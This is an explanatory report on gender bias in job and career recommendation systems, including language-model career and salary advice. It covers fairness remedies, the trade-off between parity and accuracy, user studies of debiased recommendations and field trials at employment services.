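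The children's rights organisation Plan International tested a later model, ChatGPT 5.3, and found clearer stereotypes. Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026) reports that the model suggested careers such as nursing and childcare to users who identified themselves as girls, and careers such as medicine and firefighting to boys. The testers used a private browser window to keep earlier conversations from affecting the answers. Demokraatti gives examples but no rates, so it is unclear how often this happened.

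The two tests may disagree because the Italian prompts stated a field of work, which gave GPT-5 information other than gender to use. But more information does not always help. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) tested Llama and Gemma, a family of models from Google, on recommending degree courses. Both steered men towards engineering, and women and transgender people towards social policy. Women and transgender people still received many social policy courses when the prompt emphasised a strong background in engineering. Both models also matched men's stated interests better than women's, and Gemma matched transgender people's least well.

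A model can also treat women and men identically and still favour one kind of job. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) examined career essays that a language model wrote about women and men. With a deliberately biased prompt, 93.5% of the essays about women gave them a stereotypically female job, and none gave them a stereotypically male one. With a neutral prompt, 67.5% of the essays about each gender gave the person a stereotypically male job. The model's output under the neutral prompt would pass a counterfactual test and satisfy demographic parity for these jobs, but its recommendations would still be poor for people of either gender who would be happier in nursing.

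### Evidence from CVs and salary advice

Two larger studies from late 2026 examined related tasks, but neither tested job recommendation, because both started from an occupation the researchers had chosen.

A study published in PNAS in November had language models both write and screen CVs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six models generate 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations and varied the applicant's gender at random. Averaged over all occupations, women's and men's screening scores were nearly equal. But women scored lower than men in some male-dominated occupations and higher in some female-dominated ones.

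The gaps were small but could still affect who gets an interview. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, who did not work on the study, puts the difference in scores at about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman was 4.8 percentage points less likely than a man to pass the first screening. Career suggestions could also contain hidden gaps in opposite directions, so an audit needs to check each occupation separately.

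In the other study, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 requests about salary negotiations to GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, varying only the candidate's first name and pronouns. All four models recommended a higher target salary for men, but the average gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama to $15,915 with Claude. Because the gap varied tenfold, a test of one model is a poor guide to the size of the gap in another.

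The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and relocation help and share options higher for men. Zhang and Kuhn found a similar pattern in the adverts that Chinese job boards showed only to women. Born and colleagues acknowledge that women may value flexibility more on average, but object to applying that average to a woman who has not stated her own preferences.

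### Telling the model to be fair

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt asking for fair recommendations. This requires no technical skills or access to the model's inner workings. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) tested whether it works for job and news recommendations.

The test used three small models from 2023 and 2024: Gemma 2 (9B), Llama 3.1 (8B) and Mistral (7B). Each prompt contained ten items from a real user's history and an instruction to act as a recommender system and suggest five items. The job histories came from the US job board CareerBuilder and the news histories from Microsoft News, with 300 users from each. The models therefore received interaction data, but as text in the prompt rather than as training data.

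A neutral version of each prompt referred to "this user". Other versions replaced those words with "her", "him" or "them", or with a role that hinted at age, such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen". The researchers compared a plain prompt with three that asked for fairness:

- The role instruction told the model that it was an unbiased recommender that did not discriminate by gender, age or other sensitive characteristics.
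- The general instruction asked it to reflect on possible biases and make sure its recommendations did not favour or disadvantage any group.
- The specific instruction was similar but named the characteristic, such as gender.

*How the pronoun gap was measured*

For each pronoun, the researchers compared the model's list with the one it gave for "this user". One of their measures was Jaccard similarity:

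overlap = items on both lists / items on either list

Two lists of five jobs that share four contain six different jobs in total, so their overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. The researchers averaged the overlap over all users for each pronoun and subtracted the lowest average from the highest. If the averages were 0.60 for "her", 0.70 for "him" and 0.68 for "them", the gap would be 0.10. A gap of zero means all three pronouns changed the list to the same extent on average.

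| Gap between pronouns, job recommendations | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Role instruction | 0.167 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| General instruction | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.129 |
| Specific instruction | 0.180 | 0.027 | 0.080 |

The fairness instructions widened the gap in seven of the nine cases. Only the specific instruction narrowed it, and only for Llama and Mistral. With Gemma, the same instruction almost tripled the gap. Mistral's improvement disappeared when the researchers compared the meanings of the job titles instead of looking for exact matches. An instruction about bias may widen the gap by giving more weight to a pronoun that would otherwise have had little effect on the model's output.

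The largest fairness improvement that Rotar and colleagues report from instructions, 74%, is for age, not gender. With the general instruction, the standard deviation of the overlap between age groups in Llama's job recommendations fell from 0.208 to 0.054. With the plain prompt, age affected job suggestions much more than gender did, and the gap between age groups ranged from 0.35 to 0.57, depending on the model.

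A low score on this measure does not prove that women and men get similar suggestions. Suppose the list for "her" shares two jobs with the neutral list, and the list for "him" shares two different ones. The overlaps are equal, so the gap is zero, even though the lists for "her" and "him" may have no jobs in common.

*Side effects*

The researchers measured accuracy by how close in meaning the suggested titles were to five other jobs in the user's record. Accuracy hardly changed in most cases, except that Llama's score for both "her" and "him" fell from 0.42 to 0.30 with one of the instructions. This was the role instruction according to the paper's text, but the general one according to the column headings in its table. Either way, the specific instruction had little effect on Llama's accuracy.

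The specific instruction had a different side effect on news. When the prompt said "her", the models suggested many more stories about women, such as women's sports and achievements, while the suggestions for "him" and "them" stayed largely the same. A woman whose reading history showed no interest in such stories would get them because she was a woman, which the instruction was supposed to prevent. The researchers detected this shift by counting gendered words. Job titles rarely contain any, so they could not run the same check on jobs, and it is unknown whether the instruction that worked best for Llama's job suggestions also overcorrected them.

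The PNAS study found a similar problem in CV screening. Carrasco Farré says asking the models to be neutral had almost no effect, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores too far, by more than 20%. Larger or newer models may follow fairness instructions better, but a company that relies on such instructions needs to test them on its own model and task, and again whenever the model changes.

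### Remedies that work from outside the model

Many career services send their users' questions to a model that another company runs, so they cannot see or change its embeddings. That rules out projection debiasing, fairness penalties and adversarial debiasing. They also cannot rebalance the training data, because only the developer can retrain the model. A service that downloads an open model such as Llama or Gemma could use these methods, but Rotar and colleagues point out that retraining takes a lot of computing power.

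A service can still remove gender cues by deleting names, pronouns and titles from a question or CV before sending it, and by turning off the chatbot's memory. This should prevent the differences that names and pronouns caused in the tests, but subtler clues remain. In the PNAS study, software could identify the intended gender of 81% of the CVs after the researchers had removed direct references to it. Language models wrote those CVs, and they may write in a more stereotyped way than people do.

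Of the proposed remedies, re-ranking transfers best to language models, because it needs only a finished list. A service could ask the model for 30 jobs, then choose ten that meet a target for pay or for the share from male-dominated occupations. LinkedIn's algorithm needs only the order of the list, so it would work even though a chatbot gives no scores. But re-ranking cannot add a job that the model left out of the 30, and when someone uses ChatGPT directly, there is no service to reorder the answer.

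A service could also let a conventional recommender choose the jobs, apply any of the earlier remedies to it, and use the language model only to explain the choices. The service would still need to check the explanations for gender differences like those in GPT-5's adjectives. A woman may be less likely to apply for a management job if the chatbot recommends it for her empathy and never mentions her leadership.

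## What parity costs in accuracy

Making women's and men's recommendations more alike usually makes a recommender somewhat less accurate, but a few of the debiased systems were as accurate as the originals or slightly more so. These exceptions don't contradict the theoretical trade-off between parity and accuracy, because it applies to the best model that could be built from the data, and the experiments compare particular models that fall short of it.

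### Why parity cannot improve the best possible fit

A fairness constraint rules out some models and adds none. If the model that fits the data best already meets the constraint, the constraint costs nothing. Otherwise designers must settle for a model that fits less well. *Cherry on the Cake* (2024) explains the trade-off this way, and Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, turn it into a formula:

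cost(τ) = lowest error with fairness of at least τ − lowest error with no constraint

The loss in accuracy is never negative, and it never falls as τ rises, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer models to choose from. For fairness measured as the difference between two groups' rates, Menon and Williamson prove that each further step towards parity reduces accuracy by at least as much as the last. The proof does not cover measures based on a ratio, such as epsilon.

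In the Facebook page example, 20 of the 100 men and five of the 100 women were developers, and the numbers for nurses were the other way round. Suppose a system shows each person one of these two jobs, and a hit is a person who sees the job they hold. If the system knows only people's gender, or whether they like the page, the average number of hits is

hits = 25 + 15 × (share of men who see "developer" − share of women who see it)

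Showing "developer" to all the men and "nurse" to all the women scores 40 hits. The system that relied on the page showed "developer" to 80% of men and 20% of women, which scores 34. Showing "developer" to equal shares of men and women scores 25, so full parity loses 15 of the 40 hits.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the length of the list. If everyone saw both jobs, all 50 developers and nurses would be hits, and women's and men's lists would contain the same jobs. Real lists of 10 or 20 jobs have spare places too, which is probably one reason some experiments found only small losses.

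*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) notes that a system making yes-or-no predictions can have both the highest accuracy and full parity only if the outcome is unrelated to gender. Many occupations are far from meeting that condition.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the lowest possible error at each level of fairness. Suppose a system decides whether to show someone a job. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate rule shows it to everyone with at least a 50% chance of being suited to it. To narrow a gap between two groups of equal size with the least loss of accuracy, the system raises this threshold for one group and lowers it equally for the other, for example to 60% and 40%. This changes the decisions the system was least certain about. Hiding the job from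 someone with a 55% chance raises the probability of a mistake only from 45% to 55%.

Such an estimate could help show whether a method appears to lose no accuracy only because it was compared with a weak model. But it covers yes-or-no decisions, and nobody has yet applied it to ranked lists of jobs.

Setting a separate score threshold for each group loses the least accuracy in reaching parity, but it may also be the hardest method to defend legally, because it treats a woman and a man with the same score differently. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) cites research by Cruz and Hardt in which methods that changed the data or the training never beat separate thresholds set on the best available models.

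### Why some studies report parity at no cost

A model that isn't already the best possible can become both more accurate and fairer. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, found this in US property tax, where officials tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones. In simulations, adding details about each home usually made the valuations more accurate, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time.

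Better data can help job recommenders as it helps property tax assessments, but only up to a point. With perfect valuations, the tax would be fair because everyone would pay in proportion to what their home was worth. But a recommender that perfectly predicted people's jobs would reproduce the existing split between women's and men's occupations.

A fairness penalty can also improve accuracy by reducing overfitting. The model then fits its training data less closely but may predict better for new users. Islam and colleagues suggest this is why recall rose slightly with their full method on MovieLens. But the rise amounts to only about four of the roughly 1,480 people in the test, so it could easily be due to chance.

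Other apparent gains come from comparing models with different designs. Islam and colleagues' full method was far more accurate than an ordinary neural network on the Facebook data, but the gain came from pre-training, not from the fairness corrections.

### The methods side by side

The table shows each method's main results before and after the correction.

| Method and data | Study | Accuracy | Gender gap |
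|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of women and men, Facebook majors | Islam and colleagues | Recall at 10: 40.2% → 31.5% | Epsilon: 0.785 → 0.442 |
| Projection and penalty, Facebook majors | Islam and colleagues | Recall at 10: 55.9% → 55.1% | Epsilon: 0.376 → 0.302 |
| Projection and penalty, MovieLens occupations | Islam and colleagues | Recall at 5: 66.7% → 67.0% | Epsilon: 0.188 → 0.083 |
| Gender deconfounding, adult education courses | Krause and colleagues | NDCG: 0.73 → 0.73 | Average difference in rank: 3.80 → 1.43 |
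| Adversarial training, Dutch CVs | Rus and colleagues | Chosen industries identified: 37% → 21% | Predicted industries: 7.6 → 6.0 points; yearly pay: €1,680 → €180 |
| Adversarial training (weakest penalty), French job seekers | Bied and colleagues | Recall at 20: 35.1% → 34.6% | Male-dominated occupations: 23.6 → 4.5 points |
| Re-ranking, LinkedIn candidates | Geyik and colleagues | Recruiters' messages: no significant change | Searches that met the gender minimums: 33% → 95% |

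Resampling seems to offer the worst trade-off between parity and accuracy among the methods tested on Facebook majors. The comparison is reasonably sound because the data and measures are the same, although the two models started from very different levels of accuracy.

Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. The two adversarial tests used the same basic technique, but one lost 16 percentage points of accuracy and the other lost half a point. Rus and colleagues gave hiding gender as much weight as predicting industries, while the French figures come from the weakest of four penalties. The studies also measured accuracy on different tasks.

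Percentage points of recall are also hard to compare across rows, because random guessing would score 29% on the MovieLens test but only 10% on the Facebook one. The gender gaps are even harder to compare, because they are measured variously as ratios of scores, places in a list, euros and shares of jobs.

Even on a single dataset, the ranking of methods can depend on how researchers measure performance. Defrance and colleagues tested ten methods on US census data. Setting separate thresholds hardly affected the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions, which stayed at about 79%. But the same method's scores had an AUC of about 70%, compared with 81% for a model with no correction. They recommend choosing the largest acceptable gap first, then comparing the accuracy of the methods that stay within it. The studies in the table have no such common limit.

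### What the accuracy scores leave out

All the offline scores count a suggestion as correct only if it matches a choice the person made. A suggestion that would have widened someone's options therefore counts as an error if she never pursued it.

Of the 100 women in the example, 20 became nurses and five became developers. Showing "nurse" to all of them scores 20 hits. Showing each job to a random half scores 12.5 on average, from ten nurses and 2.5 developers. Suppose ten of the women who saw "developer" would have gone into the field if someone had suggested it in time. The score would still be 12.5, the same as if those ten had no interest in the work, because the records show only what the women did without the suggestion.

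Dutta, Wei and colleagues argue in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) that researchers should measure accuracy against ideal, unbiased data. They prove that there are always ideal data on which the same model is both as fair and as accurate as possible, even if it shows a trade-off on the real data. But they do not prove that these ideal data describe a labour market without discrimination. If women and men still wanted somewhat different jobs in such a market, full parity could reduce accuracy there too.

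*An experiment with two sets of answers*

Defrance and colleagues tested how fairness affects accuracy using data on 856 school students. The dataset contains people's guesses about how well each student would do, which are probably biased, and the students' actual results. The researchers trained models on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when judged against the guesses, which is the usual test, but more accurate when judged against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the usual test did worse when judged against the actual results.

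This is good evidence that the usual test can mislead, though the dataset is small and the actual results may contain some bias too. Job datasets rarely include a second set of answers to test against, because nobody has a record of the careers people would have had without barriers.

*Different kinds of bias*

Whether a fairness correction brings a model closer to the truth depends on what is wrong with the data. Label bias means the recorded outcomes are wrong, as when an employer rejects a suitable woman and the data label her unsuitable. Selection bias means some kinds of people are more likely to be missing from the data, such as women who gave up looking for technical work.

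*How to be fair?* (2024) discusses simulations by Wick and colleagues, who called the trade-off between accuracy and fairness a false notion. All but one of their fairness-aware models failed under selection bias. The paper also finds that reweighting the data corrects selection bias but not label bias, so it would not repair records of unfair rejections. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) warns that training with a fairness constraint on biased data does not guarantee fairness on unbiased data. A job board that imposes parity may get closer to what people would choose without barriers, but this is not guaranteed.

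### Whether to follow gendered preferences

The loss of accuracy from parity matters more if differences between women's and men's past choices reflect what they want, because a drop in recall can then mean that people get worse recommendations.

*The case for following preferences*

*Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) describes a university careers fair with three equally qualified students and three employers. Each student prefers a different employer, perhaps because of its location or working hours. A rule that similar people must have similar chances of each interview would prevent the university from giving every student an interview with their preferred employer.

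One proposal is to allow unequal outcomes when people prefer what they get to what equal treatment would have given them. A job site could show developer adverts to a smaller share of women than of men if each woman liked her own result at least as much as the one she would get under some arrangement that equalised the rates and left men's results unchanged. A site that showed the adverts to every man and no women would fail this test if any of the women wanted them.

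In theory, ignoring users' preferences can greatly reduce how much they benefit. Kim and colleagues construct an extreme case with ten adverts, in which users benefit almost ten times as much under their rule as under strict equal treatment. This is not an estimate for a real job site. In *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) propose a looser test, which requires only that each group as a whole prefers its own outcomes. In their experiments, this test allowed more accurate decisions than parity did.

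Bied and colleagues apply the argument to public employment services. They cite economic research showing that women and men weigh commuting time against wages differently. A recommender that reflects this difference can help people find jobs they want, and ignoring it may harm the women the system is supposed to protect. In their adversarial test, recall fell more for women than for men. But they recognise that a public service has a duty to treat women and men fairly, which can conflict with giving each person the most suitable recommendations.

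*The case against copying past choices*

Islam and colleagues cite a US Department of Commerce report that attributes women's under-representation in science and technology partly to stereotypes and a lack of female role models, though they accept that some differences in career choices may reflect real preferences. A recommender that copies past choices passes the effects of these barriers on to the next generation. The careers tool they have in mind is one that young people could use with their parents and counsellors, and many of them will not yet have firm preferences for its recommendations to match.

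Kim and colleagues acknowledge that society may sometimes have good reason to override individual preferences, but their framework does not cover those cases. They also assume that people's preferences are known. A system that estimates preferences less accurately for one group can introduce a new bias.

That assumption is easier to defend for some systems than for others. A woman who tells an employment service that she will travel no more than 20 minutes has stated a preference. When a recommender infers an interest in nursing from her Facebook likes, the result is only a guess, based partly on what other women chose, and the argument for respecting preferences is a much weaker reason to act on it.

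*Equalising only the unexplained gap*

A middle position is to respect people's stated search criteria and remove only the differences that these criteria and people's qualifications do not explain. In the French data, the gap between women and men in recommendations of male-dominated occupations was 23.6 points, but only 5.8 points remained among people with the same criteria and qualifications. The middle position would therefore remove 5.8 of the 23.6 points that full parity would remove.

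Even the weakest adversarial penalty went further than that, cutting the 5.8 points to 0.9 but also removing most of the explained difference.

The weakness of the middle position is that expectations can shape what people ask for. Bied and colleagues set out a simple model of job applications, in which someone applies if

believed chance of getting the job × benefit of getting it ≥ cost of applying

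Suppose a job would be worth €1,000 to both a woman and a man, and applying takes each of them time and effort worth €100. Applying is worthwhile if they think they have at least a 10% chance of getting the job. If he puts his chance at 15% and she puts hers at 8%, only he applies. He then appears more interested in the job, although they want it equally. If applying took no time or effort, their beliefs about their chances would not affect whether they applied, so one-click applications may be better evidence of what people want.

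The same thing can happen before anyone applies. A woman who expects engineering firms to reject her may tell the employment service she is looking for administrative work. A system that equalises only the unexplained gap would compare her with men who also asked for administrative work, find no difference and leave her recommendations unchanged.

Ignoring her stated occupation would be a poor solution, since she may really want administrative work. A site could instead fill most of her list with jobs that meet her criteria and include one or two engineering jobs she is qualified for. If she applied for one of the engineering jobs, that would be better evidence of her interests than the form or other women's past choices.

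## How people respond to debiased recommendations

Recommending an engineering job to a woman can widen her options only if she is willing to consider it. In each of two experiments, people judged recommendations with and without a correction for gender bias and, on average, preferred the uncorrected ones. Employment services have run much larger trials that tracked real applications and hires, but the recommenders in those trials were not corrected for gender bias.

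### American students and college majors

*Do Humans Prefer Debiased AI Algorithms?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test with 202 students at a US university. Most were randomly assigned to use either a debiased recommender or a gender-aware one. The gender-aware recommender learned only from people of the student's own gender, while the debiased one learned from everyone and used projection to weaken the influence of gender.

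Both versions had learned from Facebook likes, but many of the students did not use Facebook, so the researchers asked them which of 48 well-known items, such as books and films, they liked. The system then suggested three majors to each student, who said whether they would consider each one as a future career. A "yes" scored 1, "I don't know" 0.5 and "no" 0.

The debiased version scored 0.279 on average and the gender-aware version 0.372, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Students also seemed slightly less willing to use the debiased version again (3.20 against 3.47 on a five-point scale), but that difference could be due to chance.

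The researchers also asked whether women or men dominated each suggested career.

| How the student saw the career | Average acceptance |
|---|---|
| Dominated by the student's own gender | 0.364 |
| No clear answer | 0.342 |
| Dominated by the other gender | 0.230 |

Students seem to have avoided careers they associated with the other gender more than they sought out careers they associated with their own. When asked directly, only 2% agreed that they did not want a career dominated by the other gender, but Wang and colleagues suspect that some gave the answer they thought sounded better. The researchers add that avoiding a field need not reflect prejudice, since people may expect worse treatment there.

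When the team later analysed women and men separately, they found that the avoidance came from the men. Men's average acceptance was 0.467 for careers they saw as male-dominated and 0.145 for those they saw as female-dominated. Women accepted both kinds about equally often. The study therefore provides no evidence that women turn down male-dominated careers when a recommender suggests them.

*How much the avoidance explains*

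Wang and colleagues suggest that students' avoidance of careers they saw as dominated by the other gender may partly explain why the debiased version did worse, but it can explain only a small part of the gap. Students saw 25% of the debiased version's suggestions as dominated by the other gender, compared with 15% of the gender-aware version's. Even if all the extra suggestions had replaced careers that students associated with their own gender, average acceptance would have fallen by only about 0.013 (10% of the difference between 0.364 for own-gender careers and 0.230 for other-gender careers). The actual gap between the two versions was 0.093.

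A more likely cause is that the debiased version also corrected for popularity by leaving out the part of each score that reflects how common a major is. This made it more likely to suggest unusual majors, and students may have been more willing to consider a familiar one such as psychology. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of removing gender.

*Other problems with the comparison*

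The debiased version was also trained on all the Facebook users, and each gender-aware model on only the women (60%) or only the men (40%). That may be why the debiased version looked more accurate as well as fairer in the offline test.

Neither version was accurate enough to be useful. The students saw three majors each, and NDCG for the top three was 0.0050 for the debiased version and 0.0009 for the gender-aware one. Ranking the 1,380 majors at random would score about 0.0015. The students were therefore judging suggestions that probably had little to do with their interests, so the experiment is a poor guide to how people would react to a good debiased recommender.

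The measured gain in fairness was also small, with non-parity falling by only 2%. When the team later repeated the test on 25 random splits of the data, non-parity fell by 18%, but accuracy remained close to chance. The suggestions changed more visibly. Computer science made up 4.8% of the debiased version's suggestions to men and 4.1% of those to women, whereas the gender-aware version had suggested it only to men.

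The students were also poorly suited to the study, since a quarter were graduate students and 82% of all participants said they had already settled on their major. Wang and colleagues found that being open to changing majors predicted acceptance better than any other factor they tested. Only about 37 students were open to changing, which is too few to show how undecided people respond.

### German adults and evening classes

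Krause and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fairer comparison, in which both versions used the same type of model and the same training data. For the debiased version, they chose gender deconfounding, which had done best in their offline comparison.

The analysis covered 378 women and 384 men recruited online in April 2024. Each participant made ten choices, picking one adult education course from four each time. The system then ranked 50 other courses for them. Half the participants received ordinary recommendations and the other half debiased ones. Within each half, some participants first read a short explanation of gender bias.

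Unlike the American system, both versions clearly reflected people's tastes. Participants ranked ten courses, five that the model predicted they would like and five that it predicted they would dislike. On average, they put between 3.6 and 3.8 of the five predicted favourites in the top half of their ranking, compared with the 2.5 expected by chance. The ordinary version did slightly better overall, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

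Participants then rated their top five courses and the overall quality of the recommendations. The ordinary version scored significantly higher on both, but the preference came entirely from women. Men rated the debiased version slightly higher, though not significantly.

The effect on women was modest. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that they were about 0.4 points less satisfied with the courses on a seven-point scale when they received the debiased version. Across all participants, the version people received explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

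*Explaining the bias to users*

The idea of adding an explanation came from a follow-up questionnaire to the American study. The 20 people who answered it said that information about gender bias would make them more likely to accept debiased recommendations.

Krause and colleagues tested this with a text of a few sentences. It explained that AI systems learn from historical data, tend to suggest stereotypical courses and may therefore keep people from developing their potential. It also said that an algorithm had removed these stereotypes from the recommendations readers were about to see. This was untrue for half of the readers, who received the ordinary recommendations so that the researchers could separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendations.

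The explanation had no significant effect on ratings of either version. Average satisfaction was the same or slightly higher among people who had read it, so a small benefit is possible. The researchers did not check whether readers had understood the text, and they suggest a longer or simpler one might work better. They also cite research in which evidence about stereotypes made people's bias worse. The result is a reason not to rely on a short notice, but it provides little evidence about whether a conversation with a careers adviser would help.

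### Why women and men may have reacted differently

The two studies found resistance in different groups. In the American study, men avoided careers they associated with women, while women showed no such pattern. In the German study, women preferred the ordinary recommendations to the debiased ones, and men had no clear preference. The results aren't directly comparable, because the American analysis compared types of career and the German one compared two recommenders. But they make it hard to argue that women in general dislike debiased recommendations.

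The training data may explain why women preferred the ordinary recommendations. Women made up 74% of the people the German model learned from, so its ordinary version may have fitted women's tastes better than men's, leaving women with more to lose from any change. Krause and colleagues propose training one model mostly on women and another mostly on men. If the preference for ordinary recommendations switched to men with the second model, the gender majority in the training data would be the cause.

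The courses themselves may also matter. The catalogue covered general adult education, and in the training data women had chosen more courses in sport (mostly yoga, Pilates and similar classes), culture and languages, while men had chosen more in media, politics and soft skills. A woman who prefers a yoga course to a leadership course may still want to see management vacancies. Debiasing seems harder to justify for hobbies than for jobs, because a gender gap in yoga classes has little effect on women's pay.

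Krause and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that women may feel less confident than men in unfamiliar settings. They cite a LinkedIn report that women tend to apply for jobs only when they feel particularly well qualified. But in their own survey, women were more willing to enter a male-dominated career than men were to enter a female-dominated one, so the confidence explanation fits the evidence less well than the other two.

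### Why answers in a survey may differ from decisions

Both experiments took about ten minutes and had no consequences for the participants. A student could say he would consider nursing without having to enrol, tell his friends or live on a nurse's salary.

This could distort the results in either direction. Krause and colleagues point out that people may choose an unstereotypical course to appear unbiased, which would make debiased recommendations look more popular than they are. The recommendations could also look less popular than they are, since a woman who has never considered surveying might reject it on a list but apply for a real vacancy after seeing that it pays more than her current job.

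People's first reactions to a career recommendation are also weak evidence of what they will decide, since the decision usually takes months. Neither study followed up with participants to find out whether anyone had looked into a suggested career or signed up for a course.

### Field trials of job recommendations

Field trials avoid some of these problems because they record what job seekers do. The largest trials compared people who received recommendations with those who did not.

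*France*

Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues worked with the French public employment service for *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (2024). In November and December 2019, the service emailed about 534,000 job seekers the names of local firms that were likely to hire. Another 267,000 received no emails. The recommendations took account of each person's occupation, how many people each firm was likely to hire, and the risk of sending too many applicants to the same firm.

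A quarter of the recipients clicked on a link. In a survey, recipients said they had applied to about 7.3% of the firms recommended to them. Behaghel and colleagues estimate that recipients would have applied to 6.2% without the recommendations, so 100 recommendations produced about one extra application.

*Sweden*

*How can AI improve search and matching?* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023) reports a trial of collaborative filtering on Sweden's largest job board, which ran for a year from April 2021. The recommender learned only from clicks. Half the users saw a list headed "Suggestions for you", and the other half saw the usual site. The trial covered 1.9 million users, and the researchers could link about 245,000 of them to employment records.

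| Trial | Effect on search | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| Behaghel and colleagues, France | Applications to a recommended firm: 6.2% → 7.3% | Short-term hires up about 1%, possibly by chance; no significant change in hires overall |
| Le Barbanchon and colleagues, Sweden | Clicks on recommended vacancies up 44%; all clicks up 0.4% | Employment up about 0.7% within six months |

The Swedish result is more encouraging because the effect on employment is statistically significant. It also shows that recommendations mostly redirect attention. Users clicked far more on recommended vacancies but slightly less on others, so their total clicks hardly rose. A recommender with a gender gap could therefore change which jobs women and men apply for, even if it barely changes how much they search.

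*Effects by gender*

There is little evidence on how responses differ by gender. The French trial found no significant differences between groups of job seekers, though Behaghel and colleagues mention limited evidence that the emails helped women more than men to find short-term jobs. An earlier draft made the stronger claim that the emails raised job finding among women by 2%, partly by prompting them to search harder. The later analysis is a reason to treat that figure with caution.

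Le Barbanchon and colleagues highlight larger effects in Sweden for people who were young, unemployed or less educated. Their main results, like the French ones, concern finding work, not the pay gap between women and men. An ordinary recommender could raise employment for both groups and still steer women and men into different jobs.

### Suggestions outside a person's usual field

In an early trial by Belot, Kircher and Muller, job seekers received suggestions for occupations beyond those they usually searched for. Le Barbanchon and colleagues report that the suggestions led to more interviews for people who had been searching narrowly. A later trial that encouraged long-term unemployed people to broaden their search also had positive results.

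The Swedish recommender tended to suggest jobs further from people's stated occupation than the jobs they clicked on by themselves. It had a larger effect on whether people went to work for the recommended employer when the suggestion widened their search, especially to more distant places. This suggests that unfamiliar recommendations can lead to employment.

Employers can limit the benefit, however. In the French trial, applications in a person's own occupation were 1.5 times as likely to succeed as those in a neighbouring one. A woman who follows a suggestion into a new field may face the same disadvantage, on top of any discrimination. Recommending jobs she is already qualified for would reduce that disadvantage but not the discrimination.

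*Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience* (Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari, 2025) compared these two kinds of recommendation in a randomised trial with more than 1,250 job seekers. Both tended to help people find work. Recommendations based on an assessment of skills were particularly effective for people who had little experience or whose previous job had suited them badly. Skills might also be a better starting point for reducing gender bias, because past jobs reflect the existing division between women's and men's work. But skills can reflect it too, since people acquire many of them at work.

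None of these trials was designed to suggest occupations that run against gender stereotypes. A receptionist who follows a suggestion to try bookkeeping, for example, widens her search but stays in female-dominated work. The results show that people sometimes follow unfamiliar suggestions, but not whether they follow ones that conflict with gender stereotypes.

### The missing trial

None of these field trials compared a debiased job recommender with an ordinary one. LinkedIn's 2018 test came closest, but it changed the lists of candidates that recruiters saw, not the jobs that job seekers saw. In 2025, Krause and colleagues still listed field studies of debiased recommendations among topics for future research.

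A study modeled on the Swedish trial could randomly assign a job board's users to see ordinary recommendations, debiased recommendations or none. Sweden's unemployment records include gender and its employment records include monthly earnings, so researchers could measure whether women in the debiased group applied for different jobs, got them and earned more.

The study would need to be very large. The French estimates imply that each extra hire at a recommended firm took nearly 14,000 recommendations. Debiasing would probably change only some of the jobs on each list, so its effect on hires would be smaller still. Measuring applications would show a difference sooner, but not whether employers treated the new applicants fairly.

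### What low acceptance means for debiasing

Debiasing can work even when acceptance is low, because the number of people who consider a career also depends on how many see it suggested. Suppose a recommender suggests engineering to 100 of 1,000 women, and 23% of those 100, or 23 women, would consider it. If a debiased version suggests it to 300 women and the rate stays the same, 69 would consider it.

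The extra engineering suggestions have a downside if they replace others. If 36% of women would have considered the more typical career that engineering displaced, showing engineering to 200 more women adds 46 who would consider it but loses 72 who would have considered the other career. Average acceptance falls even though three times as many women would consider engineering. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on how closely recommendations should follow people's existing preferences.

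Unwelcome recommendations matter less on a longer list. The American students saw only three majors, so each unwelcome one took up a third of the list, whereas two unfamiliar jobs among 20 vacancies would take up a tenth. Asking people whether they are open to other fields would also help, because openness strongly predicted acceptance among the students.

Suggestions that people reject may still influence what they believe. Krause and colleagues cite research on image searches for occupations. People preferred results that matched gender stereotypes, but the gender mix in the pictures also affected their estimates of the mix in the real occupation. Seeing engineering recommended to women might similarly make it seem more normal, although neither user study tested this.

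Low acceptance of debiased recommendations is a practical problem for a commercial job board, whatever its cause. Krause and colleagues warn that a company has a reason to drop the correction if users like the recommendations less. If users reject the corrected suggestions, retraining the model on their clicks can also undo the correction, so the company would have to correct the model again after each retraining.

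The two user studies also tested only one kind of change, making the mix of recommended subjects more alike for women and men. Other gender gaps concern pay, hours or contracts within the same occupation. A woman looking for accounting work is unlikely to object to being shown the better-paid accounting jobs that similar men see.
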